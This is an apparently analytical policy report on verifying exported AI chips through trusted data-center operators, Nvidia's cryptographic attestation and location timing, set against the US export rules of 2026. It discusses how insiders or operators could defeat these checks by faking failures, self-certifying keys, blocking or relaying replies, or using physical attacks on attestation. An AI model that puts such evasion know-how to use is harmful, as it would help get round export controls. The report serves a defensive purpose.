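# Combining trusted data-center operators with chip attestation and location verification

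## What are operator custody, chip attestation and location verification?

Artificial intelligence (AI) chips are processors built to train and run AI models, usually in data centers that hold thousands of them. The United States restricts where the most powerful ones can be sent. For many destinations and customers, the seller needs an export license, which ties the chips to an approved location and holder. Once the chips are abroad, the U.S. government can no longer see them.

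Operator custody, chip attestation and location verification are three answers to that problem. Operator custody means that the company running the data center keeps continuous control of the chips, from installation to repair and disposal. In chip attestation, a chip sends a cryptographically signed reply that proves which device it is and what firmware (built-in, low-level software) it runs. Location verification means checking where a chip is. Most current proposals do this by timing the chip's replies to servers at known places.

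### Export licenses

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, writes the export rules for these chips, decides on license applications and polices compliance. Its reasons appear in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since November 19, 2026. Large amounts of computing power, BIS argues there, can train and run models that support military and intelligence work, including weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. (Following an executive order, the rule writes "Super Intelligence" where almost everyone else writes "artificial intelligence".)

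The controls date from October 2022 and have changed often. BIS tightened them a year later by extending the license requirement to dozens more countries that it suspected of passing chips on to China, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In January 2025, BIS issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, but never enforced it and formally withdrew it in the November 2026 rule. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The strongest of these chips is Nvidia's H200.

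A license may be required to export chips from the United States, reexport them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them between holders within one country. The November rule adds five countries where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips will be diverted: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also covers remote use. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", the regulations' measure of chip capacity, added up across linked data centers.

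### Diversion

Diversion means moving controlled chips to a place or holder that the export license does not allow. It typically starts with a legitimate sale. In one case CNAS describes, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Creating a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days, but exposing one can take investigators years. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told the news site Transformer that consignments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 at a time (*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, also traced restricted Nvidia chips to China through purchases by universities.

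In *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in the country. That figure is a median, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used indictments and press investigations to estimate how many chips had left legitimate supply chains, and reports on Chinese gray-market vendors to estimate how many were on sale. The two estimates were fairly close, with medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of diversion that is detected, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%. Publicly alleged cases alone add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, though courts have yet to test most of those allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China.

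Chip diversion is no longer in dispute. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of it. But on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips in them, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

The weak point is what happens after delivery. CNAS observed in 2024 that neither exporters nor Commerce officials had a reliable way of knowing who held the chips after export, and blamed this for the bluntness of the controls: a regulator that cannot tell good holders from bad has to restrict them all alike. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, made the same complaint about BIS in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

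### Trusting the company or questioning the chip

One remedy is to send the chips only to a trusted operator, a company that the licensing government relies on to keep custody of the chips and report truthfully about them. This is usually a large US cloud firm, which has a lot to lose by breaking that trust because it is subject to US courts and wants to keep buying chips.

US rules already contain versions of this idea. In 2024 BIS created an authorization called Data Center Validated End User, which lets "trusted end users" that meet certain conditions receive chips and other data-center equipment. Holders must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). The November 2026 rule is simpler. For the five countries it adds, no license is needed if the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate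 parent, is headquartered in the United States and the supplier files reports.

The other remedy is to get the information from the hardware. Each advanced AI chip already carries a unique cryptographic key. A server at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. Avellar and Grunewald report a rudimentary working prototype on H100 chips and estimate that a full system would cost under $1 million for firmware plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers. Nvidia says it has now deployed its own technology, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect and prevent smuggling. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) added that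 no company could stop smuggling alone.

How independent this evidence is of the operator depends on who runs the system. Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip manufacturers set up the landmark servers and that exporters or end users start the checks when BIS requests them. In *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) prefers a third party certified by BIS, because a company with a stake in the results would have a conflict of interest if it ran the servers. CSET's arrangement looks better for chips held by a trusted operator, since a check that the operator conducts itself adds little to the operator's word.

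### Five facts about an exported chip

A regulator may want to know more than where chips are. Avellar and Grunewald distinguish the location of chips, the legitimacy of whoever acquires or accesses them, and the purpose they serve. A slightly different division into five facts is more useful for comparing a trusted operator with chip evidence.

| Fact | What the operator can supply | What the chip can supply |
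|---|---|---|
| Which chips are these? | An inventory with serial numbers | A signed reply that identifies the device |
| How many are there? | A total from the inventory | A count of the different chips that reply |
| Where are they? | The address of the site | An upper limit on distance from a landmark server |
| Who controls them? | Ownership records, staffing, contracts | Nothing direct |
| Who uses them? | Customer records | Nothing direct |

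The operator can provide information for all five rows, but all of it depends on the operator's own records and honesty. Information from the chip does not depend on the operator's honesty in the same way, but it covers only the first three rows.

To tell whether chips are missing, a regulator must compare the number that respond with the number that should. This requires a chip registry, a record of each exported chip's identity, holder and approved site. A chip can respond only when it has power and a network connection, so one that fails to respond may be in China, or it may be broken, switched off or still in its crate. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, shows why the count still matters. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's own survey of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent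 to only about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 does not prove diversion, and Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, but the gap came to light only because someone could compare the two totals.

Knowing that a chip is in a permitted location also doesn't establish who controls it. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, a critical essay in Tech Policy Press, gives the example of a server chip in Singapore that might be running cloud services for a US company or might belong to a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China. Tracking can still reveal violations, such as a chip licensed for Singapore turning up in Shenzhen, whoever is using it. The essay therefore goes too far in treating the example as a reason to give up on tracking.

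A location check cannot show who is using a chip, because a Chinese company can rent one that never moves. Epoch AI left such rentals out of its smuggling estimate, published in April 2026, when they were generally legal. Since November, large-scale rentals of this kind have needed a license, so BIS now has a stronger reason to ask who the customers are. CNAS has described more ambitious hardware that could report how much computation a chip performed or what kind of data went into training, but BIS has to get the customer's name from the company that bills for the rental.

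### Two meanings of "attestation"

Some US bills use "attestation" to mean a declaration that a company signs, for instance that all its chips are accounted for, while in computer security it means a message that a device signs with a secret key. These are different kinds of evidence, so it helps to call the company's declaration an "operator statement" and keep "attestation" for the chip's message.

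An operator statement is a promise made by people, and the company can face penalties if it is false. It can cover anything the company knows, including who its customers are and what happened to a chip that failed. It can also be wrong even when the head office is honest, if the inventory is out of date or an employee has misled it. A chip's signed reply is much narrower, showing that whatever produced the message had access to a particular secret key. As long as nobody has extracted the key, that is good evidence that the message came from a particular chip, without a manager having to vouch for it. But the reply doesn't show whether the chip's holder is complying with the license.

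Some export rules already combine a company's certification with outside checks. Under the January 2026 policy on H200-class chips, published in the Federal Register, an independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips' performance, and exporters must certify, among other things, that the recipient has adequate security procedures. BIS relies on the exporter's certification for security because no instrument can measure whether a customer's security is adequate.

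Serial-number labels are weak physical evidence because anyone with a printer can make one. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who they allege passed an inspection by setting out non-working replica servers with the labels of machines that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and then having a powered-on chip produce a cryptographic reply, which a dummy could not do.

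### Evidence and enforcement

Inventories, inspections, chip attestation and location verification all produce evidence. They can help show that a chip has gone missing, but they don't recover it or stop it from working. Avellar and Grunewald state that the methods they survey detect violations but do not enforce compliance on their own; somebody has to investigate and then act. CSET expects location verification to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but it also sees "significant shortcomings" that it thinks policymakers have so far given too little attention.

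Enforcing rules remotely would require a different mechanism, such as the "offline licensing" that CNAS describes. The chip needs a valid digital license to run, uses it up as it computes, and slows down or shuts off when the license runs out. This would restrict a smuggled chip without an investigator having to find it. Public debate often confuses such licensing with location checks. Nvidia has objected to "kill switches" in its products, but Transformer points out that checking location by timing a chip's replies does not require one.

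Without a mechanism of that kind, the value of evidence depends largely on how well BIS can respond to it. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million requested for the 2027 fiscal year would be enough. A trusted operator makes the response easier, because BIS knows which company to call and can penalize it or refuse its next order. This works only while the company controls the building.

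So a government that has placed its chips with a trusted operator already has an inventory, regular reports and somebody to hold responsible. Signed and timed replies from the chips would provide evidence about three of the five facts, all of which the operator already reports. What would the replies add to the operator's reports?

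## What does control by a trusted operator establish, and where does it stop?

An operator's claims about its chips depend on records kept from delivery until the last chip is sold or scrapped. Some of these records have counterparts at another company or in a government database. Outsiders will find it much harder to check records that exist only in the operator's own systems.

### The chain of custody

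The table follows a chip through a typical data center. Practice varies between companies, and a license can require an operator to keep records it would not otherwise keep.

| Stage | Typical record | Who writes it | Who else may hold a matching record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Receiving report | The operator's warehouse | The seller, the carrier and the US government |
| Installation | Rack map, list of serial numbers | The operator or its installer | Usually nobody |
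| Access control | Door logs, camera footage, login records | Whoever guards the building and administers the machines | The landlord, if the operator rents |
| Inventory | Log of chips on site | The operator | Usually nobody |
| Repair | Fault report, replacement order | The operator | The manufacturer, if the failed chip goes back |
| Disposal | Invoice or certificate of destruction | The operator or its contractor | The buyer or recycler |
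| Reporting | Periodic report to BIS | The operator or its supplier | Nobody independent |

Outsiders have the most evidence about whether the operator received the chips. Before a shipment leaves the United States, the exporter files its details electronically with the government and gets a transaction number as proof of filing. The carrier issues a waybill or bill of lading, which lists the goods and the parties, and keeps its own tracking data. Avellar and Grunewald propose that an auditor take a random sample of chips and compare all of these records with the license and the operator's receiving report. To hide a missing chip, someone would have to falsify records at more than one company.

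The comparison gets harder with every resale. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will use them, but others pass through server builders, a few large distributors and a scattered network of small resellers. Following the paperwork through foreign firms may be impractical without help from their governments. A big cloud company that buys from Nvidia or a server builder avoids most of this difficulty, so trusted operators have an advantage that has little to do with their honesty.

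Fewer outside records exist once the chips are installed. BIS can use license applications and export filings to total the chips shipped to a site over the years, but not to determine how many are still there. The ordinary record-keeping rules do not require an inventory log, so no one has to keep one unless a license adds that duty.

An inspection can fill the gap, but only for the day it takes place. In Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the company first hands over its license, serial numbers, rack map, receiving logs and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors then check a random sample of chips against the list. They see the racks themselves, but they rely on a list that comes largely from the company.

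Chips can legitimately leave a data center for repair, which could provide cover for theft. At the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, researchers found that about 0.45% of a fleet of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips needed physical replacement each year. This rate is rough because it represents only about five chips a year. At a site with 100,000 chips, it would mean 450 replacements a year. An employee there might steal a few dozen working chips by reporting them as failed, without noticeably changing the failure rate. To hide the loss of 10,000 chips in one year, the site would have to report more than twenty times the normal number of failures. Returning failed chips to the manufacturer would help detect small thefts too, because the manufacturer would have its own count.

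A chip is still useful after the trusted operator disposes of it and gives up custody. US export law still covers the chip after resale, and foreign buyers can face penalties under it. Nvidia and the server builders, however, are responsible for later buyers' actions only if they knew that a reseller meant to divert the chips. A retired chip that an operator sells therefore goes back into the kind of market where smugglers buy chips.

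### Custody as a legal duty

The 2024 Data Center Validated End User program required some of this record-keeping. Its inventory logs and twice-yearly reports provided a running account of the chips on site, rather than a total of past deliveries. The ordinary rules don't require such an account.

In January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS split the program into "Universal" and "National" authorizations. The Universal authorization let companies from the United States and certain allied countries build data centers around the world under a single approval. BIS split the program because custody can be divided among several parties, as the law firm Kelley Drye explains in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025). One party may own the data center, another may guard it, a third may own the chips, a fourth may handle "logical security" (who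 can log in to the machines), and a fifth may use the computing power.

"The operator" can be several companies. Suppose a US cloud firm owns and administers the chips, while a local developer owns the building, employs the guards and buys the electricity. The cloud firm keeps the inventory and the developer keeps the door log. This may help an investigator, who can check one company's records against the other's. But the developer also has keys to the loading dock, and BIS may have little power over it.

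The program probably no longer exists. Michael Gayed, who writes an investment newsletter, reports in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) that the November 2026 rule removed the program's framework from the regulations, and he cites the section. But elsewhere in the article he mentions only its caps on computing power. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Because the program predates the AI Diffusion Rule, that leaves open whether BIS also meant to abolish the program. BIS's summary of the new rule does not mention it.

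The November rule takes a simpler approach in the five countries it adds to the license requirement. Suppliers can send chips to US-headquartered companies there without a license, but they must file reports. Gayed writes that the reports are monthly and that the first cycle begins on December 1, 2026. A supplier can report what it delivered, but it won't necessarily know what is still in the racks a year later. As BIS summarizes this exclusion from the license requirement, a US firm would qualify whether it owned a guarded campus or rented a hall from a local developer.

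The exclusion covers only those five countries. In the Gulf states, a US cloud firm still needs a license, so its custody duties there depend on the conditions BIS attaches to the license. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), by Jennifer Tang and Gabrielle Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reports that members of the institute's working group thought it "quite doable" to require screened users, approved locations and auditable compliance at data centers overseas. They reasoned that the government can attach those terms to the export itself.

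### What only the operator can see

A cloud company meters its customers' use to bill them, so it knows how many chips each account used and for how long. It can also cut an account off. Nobody outside the company has a comparable view. In *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, argues that cloud companies should have to verify their customers for high-risk AI work, just as banks must verify theirs to keep out illicit money.

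From its records a provider can also work out how much computing a customer has done. Avellar and Grunewald give the formula:

computing done = peak speed of one chip × share of that speed actually used × running time × number of chips

If a customer runs 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% of that speed for 30 days, the total is about 10^24 operations. A provider that has not measured the share of peak speed can estimate it from billed hours or electricity use. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers send such totals, with supporting billing records, to BIS or an auditor twice a year, though these figures, too, would come from the provider.

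Finding out what the customer is computing is harder. Training a model for a university can look much the same on a bill as training one for a weapons laboratory. According to Tang and Tran, telling workloads apart often requires much more detailed monitoring, such as comparing patterns of use across accounts, which raises privacy problems for the great majority of customers who are doing nothing wrong. The operator knows more about the workload than anyone except the customer, but may still know little.

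Even a trusted operator may not know who its real customer is. Avellar and Grunewald describe a thorough customer background check for chip exporters, which a cloud company could copy. The company collects the customer's registration number, owners, directors and intended use, then screens them against US lists of restricted parties. Software can do much of the searching, but it will miss an owner who does not appear in its data. Tang and Tran cite reports that users linked to China have reached cloud services through intermediaries in permissive countries. In such a case, an honest operator could give BIS an accurate copy of its customer list, but the list would name the intermediary instead of the real customer.

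Some export licenses already require this kind of information. Under the January 2026 policy on H200-class chips, set out in the Federal Register, an applicant must list remote users located in, or with an ultimate parent in, any of eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The company receiving the chips must also screen out unauthorized remote users. Tang and Tran expect these promises to be hard to audit once the chips are in China, where the United States has little leverage. A US cloud firm operating in a third country should be easier to hold to them.

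### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until last month, US export rules gave operators little reason to ask whether a customer was Chinese. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center could therefore rent chips to a company that could not legally buy them.

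The new rule changes this above a threshold of 12,000,000 units of processing performance. Before a sale, the supplier must investigate the data center's customers, including their direct and indirect owners. The license requirement depends on the supplier's "knowledge" of who they are, but under BIS's general guidance, a company must inquire when it sees warning signs and may not deliberately stay ignorant.

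The threshold is not very high. In January 2025 the White House equated 26.9 million units with roughly 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. At that rate, 12 million units is about 760 chips, or fewer if they are newer and faster, while the smuggler in the first section ordered 2,400.

The rule also covers what happens after delivery, where it depends heavily on the operator. Suppose a supplier delivers 2,000 such chips in December to a data center in Spain whose customers are all European. In March the operator rents half of them to a company headquartered in Beijing. The rental is above the threshold, so under the Bureau of Industry and Security's terms, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer now needs a license. A check of the chips' identity and location would give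 the same result in April as in February, because the chips haven't moved and only a contract and some billing records have changed.

One exemption depends on the workload as well as the customer. No license is needed for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A Chinese company could rent the same 1,000 chips with or without a license, depending on what it runs on them. To apply the exemption, BIS needs to know what the chips are running, and it will have to rely mostly on the customer and the operator for that information.

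Operators that were already serving such customers when the rule came out have 90 days to obtain a license if they want to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". Gayed calculates that the period ends on February 17, 2027. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of those earlier arrangements contestable, so disputes may arise over operators' past conduct as well as their present customers.

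A customer can also try to stay below the threshold by renting from several operators. The rule adds up capacity across "linked" data centers, meaning sites networked to work as a unified whole, and Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to assess whether theirs count. But a customer could rent 500 chips from each of three unconnected operators, for 1,500 in all, and each operator would be well within the limit if it had no other such customers. Chips spread out like this would be less useful, but still adequate for some work.

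Members of Tang and Tran's working group calculated that if a customer can split a sensitive job across about ten clusters, regulators would have to set their threshold around ten times lower to catch it. The lower threshold would also cover more researchers and startups. Avellar and Grunewald propose instead that cloud companies share information about suspicious customers, as banks do about fraud. This seems the better remedy, because even an honest operator can't see the whole pattern on its own.

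The Megaspeed case raises questions about both where chips are and who uses them. Besides the gap between its imports and what Nvidia found at its sites, the company is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to US chips, as Katie McQue reports for NPR in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Even if investigators located every missing processor, they would still need customer records to determine whether Megaspeed sold that access, and those records would have to come from Megaspeed itself.

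### Evidence from the party being checked

Nearly all custody evidence has the same problem. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their proposed checks rely to some degree on trusting the exporter or the chip's owner, who could falsify the documents. Choosing a trusted operator makes falsification less likely, but BIS can still check the operator's report only against old shipping records and whatever an inspector happened to see.

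Independent auditors would help, but BIS has no system for accrediting them yet, and they would tend to look where the operator told them to. Avellar and Grunewald cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose early safeguards relied heavily on inspecting facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began using a much broader range of information about each country. The equivalent mistake for chips would be to inspect an operator's declared data halls carefully without checking whether it had others.

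An operator's records can go wrong in several ways:

- Staff make mistakes, for instance by entering a serial number wrongly or failing to record a repair.
- A dishonest employee steals chips or alters the log without the company's knowledge.
- A local partner, such as the landlord or the security contractor, removes chips or lets someone else in.
- The company itself colludes, or its senior staff do. In the Super Micro case, the defendants include an executive and another senior employee.
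- The host state coerces the operator, or takes over the site and leaves the operator's name on the reports.

In any of these cases, BIS could receive exactly the report it would have received if every chip were in its rack.

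## How does a chip prove its identity, and what is left unproved?

A chip's signed reply is much harder to fake than an inventory log entry, because signing it requires a secret key that Nvidia put inside the chip and the operator has never seen.

Nvidia built this feature for confidential computing, not for export control. Confidential computing is a set of protections that let customers run sensitive work on a rented machine without having to trust the cloud company that owns it. Before handing over any data, the customer checks that the chip is genuine and runs Nvidia's own firmware. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists attestation for the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations of data-center chips. Like that customer, BIS would want facts about a machine that somebody else controls, though its concern is the chip itself rather than the data.

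### One attestation, step by step

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced the process on an H100, a Hopper chip, partly by intercepting the traffic between the chip and Nvidia's software. It runs as follows:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret key into fuses on the chip. Every chip gets a different key, and nobody can change it afterwards. Nvidia also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia device.
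2. When the chip starts up, it checks that Nvidia has signed its firmware. It then combines its fused secret with a measurement of the firmware (a short digital fingerprint, or hash) to derive a second key, the attestation key, which it uses to sign reports.
3. The party doing the checking, called the verifier, collects a chain of five certificates. They lead from Nvidia's root certificate down to the one for the attestation key, and each vouches for the next. The verifier uses its own stored copy of the root, since compromised software on the server could supply a false one. It also asks an Nvidia service whether any certificate in the chain is no longer valid.
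4. The verifier sends the chip a nonce, a random number that it has not used before.
5. The chip returns a report containing the nonce, the versions of its driver and firmware, and 64 measurement records. It signs the report with the attestation key.
6. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce. It then downloads Nvidia's list of correct measurements for those versions and compares them with the report. A single mismatch is enough to fail the chip.

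The nonce stops an operator from recording a chip's reply, selling the chip and playing back the recording at the next check. The nonce is new each time, so an old signature won't match it.

Because the attestation key depends partly on the firmware (step 2), a firmware update can change it. A chip registry should therefore record the permanent identity fused into the chip. Otherwise, an honest operator that installs a security update could appear to have swapped its chips.

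The certificate check could also help after a theft. If an operator reported 50 chips stolen, Nvidia could revoke their certificates. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, its software tells a verifier each certificate's status and the reason for any revocation, so the verifier would see the revocation if one of the stolen chips later replied. Revocation would not stop the chip from working, so a thief who never asks for an attestation could keep using it unless it also needed an expiring usage license.

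### What a valid reply proves

If every check succeeds, the verifier knows that something with access to this chip's key signed this report after receiving this nonce. It also knows that the firmware listed in the report matches Nvidia's reference values.

Nvidia describes attestation more broadly, as confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". That is a fair summary for a customer worried about malicious firmware, but it overstates what attestation proves to BIS, because a chip in a smuggler's data center can run the same firmware as one in an approved site. Even genuine firmware may be an old version with a known flaw, so a careful verifier would also require a recent version.

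The current version of *GPU Claims* defines 31 detailed claims about a chip. They cover its certificates, signatures, software versions, hardware model and device identifier, and whether its debugging functions are switched on. None of them gives the chip's location, owner or user. If someone moved an H100 from Johor in Malaysia to Shenzhen and reconnected it to the internet, it could still pass every check.

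A valid reply also does not prove that nobody has tampered with the hardware. The measurements cover firmware and settings, so they could look normal even if someone had opened the server and attached extra equipment.

The operator can also prevent a reply. Its servers and network carry the verifier's messages to the chip, and Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's design is not meant to stop whoever controls the host machine from cutting off service. Even without the key needed to forge a passing reply, an operator can easily block one that would fail the check and blame a network fault.

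### Who vouches for the chip

The whole procedure depends on a root of trust, meaning the secret key and protected circuitry inside the chip and the party that vouches for them. For an Nvidia chip, that party is Nvidia at every stage. It installs the key, signs the certificates, publishes the correct measurements and runs the revocation service.

In a guide to device attestation, Nvidia (2026) specifies that the separate security chips in some of its systems work only with attestation certificates that lead back to an Nvidia root. For its network switches, Nvidia describes a hierarchy with a root authority at the top, an intermediate one at headquarters, and others that issue certificates for individual manufacturing facilities. Those facilities need protection too, because anyone who stole an issuing key could certify devices that don't exist.

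Using another company's verification service doesn't remove this dependence. Intel's service, Trust Authority, checks evidence from Intel's own processors but forwards evidence about an Nvidia chip to Nvidia. If Nvidia's service is down, Intel's returns no result. BIS could run the H100 procedure on its own server instead, but it would still need Nvidia's certificates, reference measurements and revocation records.

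Outsiders also have trouble checking how the chip works. Gu and colleagues had to piece the design together from patents, driver code, a forum post by an Nvidia engineer and their own experiments. They could not be certain which of two internal processors performs the attestation, because Nvidia named one in a conference talk and the other in its patents. They note that this does not affect security, because both processors sit inside the protected part of the chip. A government that planned to rely on these replies would still want the full documentation, and BIS has far more leverage to get it than a university laboratory does.

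When a cloud company buys its chips from Nvidia, the arrangement gives BIS most of the independence it wants. Nvidia has an interest in selling chips, but it doesn't run the operator's data center. To make false attestations look valid, a dishonest operator would have to get help from Nvidia, steal its signing keys or break into the hardware.

Chip attestation gives less assurance when the operator designs the chips itself, because it may also control the keys and certificates. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all have their own AI chips. Suppose a company that controls its chips' keys and certificates sends 10,000 chips to a data center in the Gulf, and a senior executive helps divert 1,000 of them. The company could generate 1,000 new keys in software, certify them as belonging to genuine chips and have an ordinary server answer in place of the missing chips. Every signature would be valid,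 so for this kind of fraud, chip attestation adds nothing to an operator statement.

Self-issued attestation would still help an honest head office find out what is happening at a distant site. A technician at the site, or a landlord with keys to the loading dock, has no access to the head office's signing keys and so couldn't certify a fake chip. But BIS can't use self-issued attestation to check on the head office itself.

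BIS could recover some independence by having an outside party record each chip's public key at the factory. The verifier would then reject any key missing from that record. The company might still have copies of the original private keys, so the outside party would also need evidence that each private key was created inside its chip and never left. Open designs would make that easier to check because outsiders can inspect them, though outsiders would still have to establish that the factory had followed the designs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026), a survey of 20 possible mechanisms, notes that one group of researchers recommends open-source roots of trust such as OpenTitan and Caliptra.

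### The operator's physical access

Even when another company holds the root of trust, the operator always has physical access to the chips. As Gu and colleagues describe it, Nvidia's "threat model", the set of attacks its product should withstand, is fairly demanding. It covers attackers who control the server's operating system, try to replace the chip's firmware, or pull the chip out of its slot. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to reach the connections inside. The researchers consider these attacks difficult and very likely to ruin the chip.

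Copying a chip's key risks ruining the chip, which is a real obstacle to smuggling. To hide a diverted chip this way, a smuggler needs both the key, to answer checks at the approved site, and a working chip to sell. Each key can hide only one diverted chip. If half of all attempts destroyed both chip and key, a smuggler who wanted 1,000 working chips would have to ruin about 1,000 more. At a site with 100,000 chips and about 450 normal replacements a year, that would more than triple the apparent failure rate.

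A cheap and reliable way to copy keys would remove the obstacle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls protecting the private key the main security issue for checking location through the chip, because anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that such mechanisms need strong protection against tampering, possibly even by states.

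The best-known physical attacks so far have targeted the server's main processor rather than the AI chip. Confidential computing uses the two together. For example, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a verifier that checks one signed report from a Blackwell chip and another from an Intel processor. A successful attack on the main processor can therefore undermine the combined result.

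In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere disclosed TEE.fail, a low-cost physical attack on current Intel and AMD server processors. The news site SecurityWeek reported that the attack also broke Nvidia's attestation, which relies on those processors. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, reported that the forged evidence passed at Intel's highest trust level even though the measurements in it were nonsense. In September 2026, *DDRop*, by De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, showed that brief physical access can be enough to forge an Intel server's attestation. The paper named data-center insiders and legal compulsion among the ways an attacker could get that access.

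The manufacturers replied to TEE.fail that they had never promised to stop such attacks. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix because physical attacks were out of scope. In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated its existing position that this type of attack was out of scope. AMD also considered the attack described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* to be outside its threat model because it required physical access, but it released extra protections anyway.

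In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) agreed that the attacks need physical access but argued that the technology is supposed to withstand exactly that. Whether or not cloud customers can reasonably expect such protection, his argument is hard to rebut for export checks, because the operator whose honesty BIS wants to test has legitimate access to every server and can take as long as it likes.

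TEE.fail and DDRop compromised evidence from the main processor, not the key fused into the Nvidia chip, so a verifier that only needs to identify the AI chip can still check that chip's own signature and ignore the processor's report. But researchers have broken attestation on current server processors twice in a year with cheap equipment. AI chips stay in use for years, so BIS should plan for the possibility that someone will learn to copy their keys as well.

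### Tying the chip to a building

Because of physical attacks, ordinary cloud customers also have a reason to care where a machine is. A forged attestation reply is less likely if the machine is in a guarded data center run by a reputable company, but standard attestation doesn't identify the data center.

SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on secure internet connections that a client opens only after checking the server's attestation. The client could verify a legitimate server and still end up sending its data to a compromised machine elsewhere. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. An operator could use the same weakness to relay replies from chips that had been moved off the site, so a verifier also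 needs to time the replies.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes a test that a customer can run on a rented chip. The test measures small timing effects in the chip's memory, which differ enough between chips to identify each one, and combines them with the machine's network location. It needs no key from the manufacturer, so it could provide a check on Nvidia's root of trust, or on a cloud company that vouches for its own chips. However, the network location doesn't establish the machine's physical address, and someone would have to take the first measurement while the right chip was known to be in the right building.

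Nvidia's attestation results can include an optional entry in *GPU Claims* that identifies a chip's connections to the switches linking it with other chips. If a verifier recorded these connections at installation, different connections in a later result could mean that the chip had moved. However, technicians also change the wiring for ordinary reasons, and a thief who took the entire rack could leave the connections intact.

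Physical inspection is less elegant but works with existing chips. Scher and Thiergart describe an approach in which inspectors first confirm which chips are in a data center, and security cameras or the chips themselves then provide evidence that the chips have stayed there. An inspector could run an attestation on each machine during the visit and sign a list linking the chips' identities to the building. The list would lose value after the visit, because the evidence would then depend on cameras, locks and guards that the operator mostly controls.

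### What tamper-evident enclosures would change

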